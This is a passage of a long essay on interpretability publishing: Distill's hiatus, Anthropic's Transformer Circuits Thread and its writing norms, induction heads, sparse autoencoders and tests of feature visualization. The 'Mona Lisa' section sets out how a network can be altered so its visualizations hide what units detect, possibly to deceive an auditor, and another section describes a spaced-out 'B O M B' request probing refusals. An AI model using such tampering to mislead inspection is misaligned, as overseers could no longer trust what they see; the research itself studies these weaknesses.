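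Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had underestimated how political running a journal could get. He said that a small group whose members all knew each other looked incestuous from the outside.

### High standards and volunteer time

Several volunteers burned out. In the Distill essay, the editors blamed impossible goals and conflicting ones, such as wanting to help authors but having to reject some of them. They had trouble deciding how much they owed each author, and readers didn't see the hours they spent on other people's articles. They constantly felt they were falling short.

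Andreas Madsen, a freelance engineer who wrote a Distill article about memory in neural networks, said on the Practical AI podcast episode *Visualizing and understanding RNNs* that he waited about eight months between finishing the article and seeing it published. The journal's own estimate implied at most about four months. He praised the "amazing feedback" he got from Schubert and Olah, but he sometimes heard nothing for months and had no idea whether they would accept the article. He understood that the editors wanted to cut the wait to three months and thought they could do it with more help.

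By 2021, review had become slower still, and the editors doubted that it was worth the authors' time. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage others from starting something better, and that outsiders would hold it up as a model without knowing how much effort it took.

New jobs may also have played a part. Olah had left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped start Anthropic. In Dynamically Typed's *ML Research links*, the newsletter's writer recalled hoping, a month before the hiatus, that the new company wouldn't affect the journal. The editors' essay doesn't mention Anthropic, but in it they thank people who had helped them struggle with the decision "over the last few years", so they had been thinking about closing well before the company existed. Anthropic may have affected the timing, but it can't be the whole explanation.

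### The case for self-publication

The editors thought most papers would do better without a journal. They pointed out that posting to arXiv had already become the main way to publish in many areas of physics. Authors who publish their own work can move quickly, choose any format and work outside the scope of existing journals.

Distill's editors also argued that self-publication gives people better incentives. In formal review, authors have the most at stake but little control, while editors and reviewers have little reason to hurry. Authors who ask colleagues for comments have a strong reason to organise the process quickly, and the colleagues can focus on helping someone they know instead of deciding whether to accept the paper.

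A journal also gives collaborators a neutral place to publish, which seemed harder to replace. If researchers from several institutions publish on one person's blog, readers may assume the work is mainly that person's, which makes the others reluctant to collaborate. The editors suggested giving each article its own website, and cited David Ha, who had done this for "World Models" using Distill's template.

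Distill's editors acknowledged that journal review can catch errors and misinformation, save readers from poor papers, give junior researchers feedback, make rival groups engage with each other's criticism and, when reviewers don't know who the authors are, possibly make decisions fairer. But they doubted that journals were an effective way to get most of these benefits. They offered little to replace journal review, apart from saving reviewers' effort for the most important papers and separating review from publishing. They accepted that a few kinds of article would still need something like a journal, but didn't explain in detail which ones.

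### Authors without a famous employer

Informal review depends on whom you know, which weakens this argument. A researcher at Google or OpenAI can ask several expert colleagues. Madsen, who worked for clients for part of the year and did unpaid research with a university for the rest, got detailed comments from two specialists through Distill.

Distill also gave Madsen readers. One of the hosts of Practical AI regularly followed Distill, saw his article there and invited him on the show. Madsen writes on his website that he published in Distill, then at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020, before starting a PhD at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. He attributes later interviews and invited talks to both publications and to a popular blog post about working independently. We can't tell how much Distill contributed, but the Distill article came first, and he had no well-known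 institution behind him.

Ha's example doesn't settle the matter. He worked at Google, and his co-author on "World Models" was Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the best-known people in the field. Neither their website nor Olah's popular blog needed a journal to attract readers. Olah (2017) explained that he gave up the blog for Distill because he could serve the community better there. Four years later he was recommending self-publication. It had worked very well for him, but his success tells us little about how it would work for unknown authors.

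In its guide for authors, Distill promised recognition, a neutral place for several authors to publish together, and tens of thousands of readers. A separate website can be just as neutral, but the author has to find the readers.

### Why nobody took over

The editors considered handing the journal to other people but decided against it. They wrote in the Distill essay that much of the journal's value came from showing what a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" of publishing looked like. They felt protective of Distill and preferred to preserve it as it was rather than let the editing get worse, but others were welcome to use its template.

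This was a reasonable way to protect what they had made, but it conflicted with their wish to make room for successors. A newcomer could copy Distill's template but would not have its name, its ISSN or its many regular readers. Apart from the editing, those helped Madsen most.

The decision was also a change of direction from the 2018 update, in which Distill's editors had called recruiting more editors one of the most important steps for the journal's long-term success. But they wanted candidates who were deeply committed to its unusual values, which must have made recruitment harder. They also had no plans to let other people run versions of the journal in other fields.

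### A volunteer journal that kept growing

The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS), which publishes short papers about research software, is a useful comparison. Like Distill, it relies on volunteers and reviews submissions on GitHub. It charges neither authors nor readers. By May 2021, two months before Distill stopped, it had published almost 1,250 papers at a cost of less than $3 each, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Starting a Novel Software Journal within the Existing Scholarly Publishing Ecosystem* (2021). The money went on web hosting, permanent identifiers and archiving. In *Cost models for running an online open journal* (2019), JOSS editors Katz, Barba and colleagues estimated that the cost would stay below $100 per paper even if they paid for the services they got for free.

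Publishing can also take little labour. Bos and McCurley (2025), in *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals*, estimate that their automated journal costs about $705 a year plus $1 per article, and that each article takes ten minutes of volunteer work, which can hardly include reviewing. Money doesn't seem to have been Distill's problem, since the editors never mention it as a reason for stopping.

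The two journals differed much more in how they shared the work. JOSS started with an editor-in-chief and ten topic editors, who published about 100 papers in the first year. Three years later it was publishing 300 a year with 27 editors, according to an account by its editors on Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs. The number of papers per editor therefore rose only from about nine to eleven. If each paper had needed 50 hours of an editor's help, as some early Distill articles did, every editor would have spent 550 hours a year on them, or nearly 14 working weeks.

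The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) also had a routine for replacing editors. Its *Call for editors* invited applications, promised the best candidates a short interview, and gave new editors a three-month trial and an experienced "buddy". In a 2019 post on scaling the journal, JOSS's editors suggested that other people could start similar journals on the same software. Distill's editors had ruled out franchises the year before.

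JOSS's success doesn't prove that Distill could have grown in the same way without lowering its standards. A JOSS editor can teach a newcomer to manage the review of a software package fairly quickly, but redesigning someone's diagrams takes skill and taste that few people have. Paying editors doesn't guarantee that a publication will keep going, either. Asimov Press, a science publisher with two full-time editors, also announced a hiatus in 2026, as its founder wrote in *That's All, for Now*.

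### Lessons for volunteer-run venues

The best-supported lesson is to decide in advance how many hours an editor will spend on each article, and to tell authors. Distill's editors had realized by 2018 that mentoring took too much of their time and removed it from their official role, but they kept mentoring authors. Although they generally spent fewer hours on it than at first, each article still took significant work on top of their regular jobs.

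A venue that wants to mentor authors could do so before submission, let mentors become co-authors, and leave the decision to publish to someone who has not worked on the article. Distill's acting editors already gave it most of what this would require. The hard part would be finding enough independent people in a small field and tolerating complaints about insiders in the meantime.

Founders should also decide early whether someone else may eventually run the venue differently, because recruiting and training a successor is much harder after several volunteers have burned out.

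Distill was founded on a theory about careers, so it should have kept the records needed to test that theory. It could have asked each author whether an employer had counted the article and whether they would have written it without the journal. It had published so few articles that one person could probably have emailed every author in an afternoon.

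## The Transformer Circuits Thread: a lab's series and its writing norms

When Distill went on hiatus in July 2021, its editors advised authors to publish their own work. Olah, by then at Anthropic, did so in December 2021, when the Transformer Circuits Thread opened with a short note on its origins. Its founders would once have sent their interactive articles to Distill, but now they built their own website, as David Ha had done. They hoped to reverse-engineer the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, as the Circuits thread had done with InceptionV1.

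Anthropic hosts the Thread and its researchers decide what appears, so no outside editor can reject or delay an article. The founders left room for work with other institutions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) lists Harvard beside Anthropic. The site also kept some journal conventions. For example, the early papers end with a ready-made citation that puts "Transformer Circuits Thread" where a journal's name would go.

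### What the site publishes

By 6 July 2026 the feed of the Transformer Circuits Thread listed 54 items, not counting a link to the original Distill series.

| Kind of item | Examples |
|---|---|
| Full papers | "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021), "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) |
| Informal notes and essays | "Interpretability Dreams" (2023), "Reflections on Qualitative Research" (2024) |
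| Circuits Updates | 19 collections of short notes, from May 2023 to June 2026 |
| Teaching material | A set of exercises and some "very rough" recorded talks, both from the first month |
| Tools | Garcon, for examining the inside of large models; PySvelte, for making interactive diagrams from Python |
| Cross-posts | Two 2025 articles that live on Anthropic's alignment site |

The site had published nine items by the end of 2022 and added 19 in 2025. Seven of those 19 were Circuits Updates. The interpretability team opened the first update in that series, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), by asking readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing thoughts or early experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". Some of the notes would grow into papers, and others were points too minor to write up. The team used the same wording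 in January 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and was still using it in 2025.

The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, for example, has hiring plans, an open problem for other researchers, summaries of other groups' papers and an essay on the history of heat. It also has a recipe by Tom Conerly and four colleagues for training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They gave the loss function, the learning rate and the starting weights, and admitted that they had not tested every choice separately and had picked one setting "in an unprincipled way". Reviewers would probably have asked for those tests first, but other groups could use the recipe straight away.

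The updates also report failures. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a request for bomb-making instructions that spelled the word "bomb" as "B O M B". They had expected the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to refuse it for the same reason as a plain request. But in their attribution graph, a diagram of the features estimated to have led from the prompt to the answer, the word "make" had hardly any role. They therefore replaced "make" with "detect", and the model refused that harmless question too. The graph had led them to a real quirk of the model but could not explain it, because it mostly traced the refusal to parts of the computation that their method leaves unexplained. They reported this as a failure of the method.

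The request to treat the notes like remarks at a lab meeting is honest, but it applies equally to everything in an issue. Conerly's recipe was based on runs across several model sizes, while the open problem published in the same issue came with one brief trial in a one-layer model. Readers have to judge from each note how well supported it is.

### Simplify, define, derive, show

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the site's first paper, set the pattern for the longer articles. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and its layers of ordinary neurons then process it at each position.

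Elhage and colleagues first studied simplified transformers with no neuron layers and only zero, one or two layers of attention heads. GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers. They called the lack of neurons a major weakness, since neuron layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

They then defined their terms, with an appendix giving the shape and meaning of every symbol. Two matrices matter most at first. W_E turns a token into a vector, and W_U turns a vector into a score for every token that could come next. A model with no attention layers just multiplies the two:

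T = W_U W_E

This model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens usually follow that one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

An attention head makes two separate choices: which earlier positions to read from, and what to carry over from them. Elhage and colleagues wrote the first as a matrix A, whose entries are the shares of attention that each position gives to the others, and the second as a matrix W_OV. With one layer of heads, the model becomes a product that multiplies out into a sum:

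T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The symbol ⊗ pairs a matrix that mixes positions with one that acts on each token's vector, and Id keeps each vector at its own position. The first term is the same as the model with no layers. Each of the other terms belongs to one head *h*, so a researcher can study the heads separately and add up their effects.

The derivation also predicts a specific kind of mistake. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on both that token and the current one, but which next tokens it then favors depends only on the earlier token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" and "at" each give half their attention to an earlier "keep", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 points to the scores for both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 points to the correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also to "keep … in bay" and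 "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such "bugs" in the weights of real one-layer models.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" presents a selection of interesting entries from the matrices, describes some as "slightly cherry-picked", and links to full lists of the largest entries for several models. Another diagram shows a two-layer model running on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Readers can isolate an attention head and point at any word to see which earlier words the head draws on.

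They claimed only a limited understanding of the one-layer model, which they compared to that of someone who can query a huge database but can't hold it in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's expanded matrix has some 2.5 billion entries.

### An induction head, token by token

With two layers, heads can build on one another's output, and the team's best-known discovery comes from this. An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and count every word and the full stop as one token:

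| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it | none | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, which gives every position the entry in the table's second row.
2. At the final "cat", a head in the second layer searches those entries for "cat" and finds it at "sat".
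3. The second head copies "sat" and raises its score as the next token.

The second-layer head is the induction head. A one-layer model can't do this, because a single head compares only the two tokens themselves and has no information about what came before the earlier one.

The circuit doesn't use the meaning of words, so it should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for the matching and copying that their explanation requires. They considered whether this check was circular, since they had first noticed these heads partly because of their strong connections to the earlier layer, but argued that strong connections alone would not have made the matrices match identical tokens.

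One diagram in the paper was wrong. It showed how strongly heads in the two layers connect, which the team's software measured by the overall size of a matrix product. To save time, a programmer had rearranged the product in a way that preserves some properties of a matrix but not its size. The original diagram showed connections from only one first-layer head, while the corrected one shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a second first-layer head. The team marked the error at the original diagram and put the old and new versions side by side lower on the page. The basic account of induction heads did not change.

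### Six arguments for one claim

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use text earlier in its input, for instance by picking up a task from a few examples.

They could no longer read the answer from the weights, because large models have neuron layers that nobody could yet take apart. So they counted any head that reliably continued repeated random sequences as an induction head, and assembled an indirect case from six arguments. They rated each argument separately for small and large models. Their ratings for the strong version of the claim, that induction heads do *most* of the work, were as follows:

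| What they did | Small models with attention only | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Watched both develop during training | Medium | Medium |
| Changed the design so that induction heads could form more easily | Medium | Weak |
| Removed heads and measured the loss of in-context learning | Strong | Not done |
| Found induction heads that translate or match abstract patterns | No rating | Shows that it is plausible |
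| Reasoned from the known mechanism | Weak | No rating |
| Extrapolated from small models | No rating | Analogy |

The design change is the neatest of these experiments. A head normally compares the current token with earlier ones through a vector called a key. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend a position's key with that of the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The blend supplies information about the previous token that would otherwise require a second layer. If induction heads cause in-context learning, one-layer models should now develop it, and they did.

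Publishing the ratings is useful because readers can see at once that the evidence is weakest for the large models people care most about. But the six arguments are less independent than they look. Several use the same measure of in-context learning, the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The team also trained each model only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

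After an abrupt change early in training, the loss on the later token was about 0.4 lower than on the earlier one in nearly every model, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. (A drop of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) Olsson and colleagues listed this uniformity among their "unexplained curiosities". Most people use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples, and large models are far better at that than tiny ones. A score that barely distinguishes them may therefore be measuring something else. If so, induction heads could explain most of the score but much less of the ability to learn from examples.

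The team defended publishing at this stage. They expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted to normalize reporting it before it was conclusive.

### Length, credit and doubt

Neither paper had a page limit. Elhage and colleagues used the space for a section on what they didn't understand, notes on efficient computation, and explicitly labelled speculation, for example that chains of heads matter more in larger models. Olsson and colleagues ended most of their arguments with alternative explanations.

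Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later called it "very long and dense and at times confusing". For *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he recorded himself reading it aloud and commenting, which took three hours. He pointed out sections that he thought wasted the reader's time and discussed which results he thought would hold up when others repeated them. An editor could have asked for some of this before publication, and might also have noticed that Olsson and colleagues place their pattern-matching head at layer 8 of 40 in a table and at layer 26 in the text.

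The author lists are long too, but they come with detailed statements of who did what, which readers of most machine learning papers have to guess from the order of the names. The 2021 paper has 25 authors. Olah discovered induction heads and drafted the article, Elhage built the small models, Olah and Nanda analysed them, and others ran the computers or tested the explanations on themselves. The statement also acknowledges that nobody could fully separate the contributions to the theory. The 2022 statement credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the idea of organising the paper as a series of arguments.

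### Comments and replications

Distill's Circuits thread had promised expert commentary but published very little. The 2022 paper on induction heads has two signed replications below the article, by invited outside researchers who were already working on the subject.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in his group's own two-layer models. To test the simple description of these heads, the group replaced a head's real attention with the idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this restored. For the first-layer head that looks one token back, the idealised pattern restored 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches restored only about 65%, and also allowing matches on the last two tokens added another 10 points. This left about a quarter of the induction head's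 effect unexplained, in some of the simplest transformers that can have such heads.

Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the paper's test to public models from other developers. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and built an interactive page where readers could inspect every head. He also disagreed with a side point, the paper's speculation about how much text a model needs to see at once before induction heads form. He had found that four tokens could be enough on artificial data. He thought the answer depended more on the data than on the model, and doubted that the question was worth pursuing.

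Both comments are good evidence that induction heads exist outside Anthropic's models, and Scherlis's percentages go beyond anything in the 2021 article. Neither commenter tested the paper's main claim, that these heads account for most in-context learning. Nakkiran's experiments in the adversarial examples discussion, by contrast, narrowed what the authors could claim.

Later peer-reviewed work made a similar distinction. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2024, describes the evidence for induction heads as robust. It calls their appearance at the same time as the jump in training an "interesting coincidence", and says only that they may be critical for in-context learning.

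Anthropic used the same space under the 2021 paper differently. Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote the comments there, which consist of the correction described above and a February 2023 summary of what other people had since found. The summary includes researchers who proposed alternatives to the team's own theories. It is helpful to newcomers, but it is an author's account of how his own paper had fared.

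### What other researchers adopted

Anthropic's team had an unusually large influence on mechanistic interpretability, which was a small field. In April 2024 the team had 17 members and estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in the field worldwide, so about a third of the people paid to do this work were on the team and already followed its habits.

Other groups chose to adopt some of those habits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* as a web article, marked the first authors and core contributors with symbols as Anthropic does, and cited the Transformer Circuits Thread as though it were a journal. The Bau Lab, a university research group, wrote a reading guide that traces Anthropic's papers back to Distill and covers academic work extending the 2021 method to the neuron layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability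 team began posting short progress updates in 2024 and credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration.

The stricter tests mostly came from other places. Researchers at Redwood developed causal scrubbing, in which they swap parts of a model's activations for others that should make no difference if an explanation is right, and see whether the model still performs. They used it to examine induction heads more rigorously than Anthropic had. In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks, Rager and colleagues gave their circuits a score for faithfulness:

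faithfulness = (circuit's performance − performance with everything removed) / (full model's performance − performance with everything removed)

If the full model scores 5 on some measure, the circuit alone scores 4.2, and a model with everything removed scores 1, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.8. The researchers also removed the circuit to test whether the model still performed well without it, and asked people to rate whether the circuit's parts were easier to interpret than neurons.

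Anthropic's researchers summarised this work for their readers in April 2024 and pointed out a flaw. The method counts whatever the autoencoder fails to capture as part of the circuit, so an autoencoder with no features would yield a small, faithful circuit that explained nothing. Someone therefore still has to inspect what a circuit contains, even when it scores well.

Anthropic also ran controlled tests. For *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), which changed a model's design to make its neurons easier to understand, the team judged neurons in randomised, blinded experiments. In the April 2024 update, Lindsey compared altering a feature with altering a model's activations by the same amount in other directions, and criticised his first control as too weak. The site lacked a common test on which outsiders could compare methods. In 2025, Aaron Mueller, who worked on "Sparse Feature Circuits", and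 many colleagues released one, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. On one of its two tasks, finding the variables a model computes with, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw activations.

### Criticism of the culture

In "Mechanistic?" (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued that the field's name had come to mean several things. In its strictest sense, "mechanistic" work must make a causal claim. More loosely, the word covers any study of a model's insides, and some people now use it for interpretability in general. It also names a community, which grew up beside an older group of researchers who had been studying the insides of language models for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe saw the confusion as a symptom of a divide between the two communities.

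The most famous claim on Anthropic's site does not meet the strictest definition, because Olsson and colleagues themselves rated their evidence about large models as correlational. The complaint about older work is harder to judge from the papers. Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier studies of attention heads and said that few of their own mathematical observations were new, naming one paper that had already derived the structure of their expansion. But they said they couldn't do justice to the wider research on language models' internals, and referred readers to a review.

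The team later made more effort to cover recent work, adding summaries of other groups' papers to some updates and correcting omissions. In April 2025 Chen and Joshua Batson described features that many researchers had dismissed as noise because they are active on a large share of tokens. Three days later they added a discussion of two related papers and thanked Nanda for pointing them out. A reviewer might have caught the omission before publication, but would probably have taken longer than three days.

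Other critics worried about how convincing the site's articles are. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a commenter noted that the field had already produced methods that persuaded their inventors with pretty pictures but later turned out to work less well than everyone thought. The worry was partly justified for softmax linear units, since by April 2024 Olah and Adam Jermyn had concluded that the design wasn't the right approach to the problem. They said so in a note about a new working group, where few readers of the 2022 paper would think to look.

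In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that putting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually makes it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that most papers obscure this by reporting the damage on a linear scale. If a model's loss is 3 normally and 9 with one layer's output removed, an autoencoder that "recovers 96%" of the difference leaves the loss at 3.24, and lowering a good model's loss by 0.24 can take an enormous amount of training. Conerly and colleagues reported their results this way, with 84% to 98% recovered. They also wrote that a low loss was not their real goal, and their colleagues warned that it could be a poor guide to whether the features were useful.

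In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads, cast doubt on the usefulness of those features. It reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful requests of a kind missing from the training data. In one of the informal updates it had modelled on Anthropic's, the team said it would give the method lower priority.

Tom Henighan had offered a defence of sorts in his essay on heat, in Anthropic's April 2024 update. Physicists once wrongly believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, but Sadi Carnot used that theory to work out principles of the steam engine that still hold. Henighan argued that the theory behind sparse autoencoders might likewise prove wrong and still be useful. Carnot is a favourable example, since people tend to remember the wrong theories that proved useful. Henighan also wrote that one of the main challenges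 for interpretability researchers would be designing experiments that could show their theories were wrong.

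## Feature visualization: whether pictures persuade beyond the evidence

Critics of Anthropic's site worried that attractive pictures convince people too easily. Researchers have examined this most closely for feature visualization, which Distill articles used to show what a neuron in an image network responds to. They have asked people to predict a network's behaviour from the pictures and have built networks that produce false ones. Others have run similar tests on the collections of example sentences used for the same purpose with language models.

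### From noise to a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked with GoogLeNet, another name for the InceptionV1 network that the Circuits thread later studied. Their method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Fill an image with random noise and run it through the network.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output of the chosen neuron.
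3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the output.
4. Repeat. The article's own images took 2,560 rounds.

On its own, this procedure gives an image full of fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. The article relates them to adversarial examples. To get a readable picture, the researcher has to regularise, favouring some kinds of image over others. One way is to blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes. A third is to use a second model, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic, but then it is hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

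The choice of penalty can change which image is selected, even when the network stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher scores images by subtracting a penalty for roughness from the neuron's output. A speckled image has an output of 20 and a roughness of 30, while a picture of fur has an output of 8 and a roughness of 2. With a penalty of 0.25 per unit of roughness, the speckled image scores higher, 12.5 to 7.5. With a penalty of 0.5, the fur scores higher, 7 to 5.

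A researcher could avoid all this by searching a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the neuron most. The article's main argument for making images instead was that optimisation separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes, for example, usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which matters. Google Research's short announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), went further and said that the team could visualise what every neuron in the network detects.

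The Distill article was more careful, warning that optimisation usually produces one extreme example, which can hide other things the neuron responds to. In one case, a single image with eyes and downward curves suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the team rewarded the procedure for producing several different images, some had no eyes. The neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon. The article also linked to an appendix with a picture for every channel in the network (a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image), so readers could look beyond the examples in the text.

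### What people can predict from the pictures

If a picture explains a channel, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs will excite that channel. A group based mainly in Tübingen tested this twice. In the first study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed ten people reference images for a channel, then asked them which of two new photographs strongly excited it. Some of the reference images were synthetic, made with the Distill method. Others were photographs that strongly excited the channel, and the researchers included these only as a simple baseline.

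The second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), directly tested the claim about causes. The researchers took a photograph that excited a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. In one copy the patch hid the area that mattered most to the channel, and in the other it hid an area that mattered least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. A feature visualization that isolates the cause should help a lot with this task.

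| Reference images | Borowski and colleagues: choose between two photographs | Zimmermann and colleagues: choose between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66 to 67% |

Guessing would score 50% in both experiments. In the first, the synthetic images helped considerably, but the photographs helped more, and people who saw them also answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second, with 23 people, the gap was wider: they scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

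A defender of the method could object that photographs have an unfair advantage, since the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want to understand what a network does with natural images. They added that their questions used only the most and least exciting photographs, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on how useful the pictures are.

In the second study, which recruited 323 people online, the synthetic images raised accuracy by seven percentage points. Each participant answered 18 main questions, so the images added little more than one correct answer per person. Anyone who ignored the references and always chose the copy in which the main object stayed visible would have scored about 63%. The study's two first authors took the test and beat the online participants by only one to six points, so the participants' carelessness doesn't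 explain the result.

The square patches had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. Participants spent only four to nine seconds on a question, whereas "Curve Detectors" was based on months of work on ten neurons and combined the synthetic images with several other kinds of evidence. The results show that the pictures alone give people little of the causal understanding that was supposed to be their advantage over photographs, but they don't show that feature visualization is useless to a specialist.

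The first study also tested whether published examples are unusually clear. Participants did slightly better on channels chosen for being easy to interpret, mostly from the Distill article's selection, than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### A network that shows the Mona Lisa

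Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, set out to make the method fail. They took InceptionV1 and built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut. The trick depends on a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers, D one that responds to doughnuts, and *k* a very large number. The new unit, A, then works roughly like this:

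B = max(0, D − *k*E)
C = max(0, F + *k*E − *k*)
A = B + C

If *k* = 1,000, F = 8 and D = 3, a photograph gives E = 1, B = 0 and C = 8, so A copies the feather unit. A synthetic image gives E = 0, B = 3 and C = 0, so A copies the doughnut unit. Feature visualization begins with noise, which E classifies as synthetic, and every later version of the image looks synthetic too. A therefore copies the doughnut unit throughout the optimisation.

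Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit for every unit in the last layer and could make the visualizations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a different network produce nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy.

This requires someone to tamper with the network. A company might do so to hide something from an outside auditor who relied on the pictures, though the researchers did not know whether that would ever be realistic. They were more interested in whether ordinary networks have the same weakness.

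To find out, they compared the activity that different images cause in each layer of an unaltered InceptionV1. Two photographs of cats cause fairly similar activity, more so than a cat and an aeroplane. A good visualization of the "cat" output should therefore cause activity similar to that caused by cat photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was about as low as it was for pictures of aeroplanes, flowers or pizza. It rose only in the last third.

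This is a reason for caution, but the evidence covers only visualizations of one layer in one network. Photographs of the same animal also share backgrounds and lighting that a visualization leaves out, which may explain some of the difference.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well feature visualizations can predict a unit's output. At best, feature visualization finds the images that give a unit its highest and lowest outputs. Suppose these outputs are 1 and 0. One unit might give 0.9 for nearly every other image and another might give 0.1, yet both could have exactly the same visualizations. The only safe prediction for a new image is 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5 and can be made without the pictures. No way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for much simpler kinds of function.

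The proof concerns the worst case, so it gives little evidence of how often trained networks contain such units. They advised using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and looking at photographs as well.

### A neuron that seemed to know about songs

Researchers can't easily make a picture of a neuron in a language model, so they usually look at the texts that excite it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with BERT, a Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most excited neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

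The researchers then tested how common this was. Two people noted any pattern they saw in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had excited a neuron, had excited a random direction (a mixture of neurons with random weights), or had been picked at random from a dataset.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
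| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, since random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. Neurons also averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences change with the dataset. They recommended checking every interpretation on several datasets.

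### Feature pages for networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to do better, because they are designed to find directions that each have one meaning. Researchers commonly give each feature its own web page, which shows the texts that activate it most and highlights the words responsible. Many pages also show texts that activate it weakly and the words it makes more likely to come next. "Towards Monosemanticity" (Anthropic, 2023), a study of a one-layer transformer, included a browser of such pages so that readers could explore the features themselves. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model describe them and use a separate test to score the descriptions.

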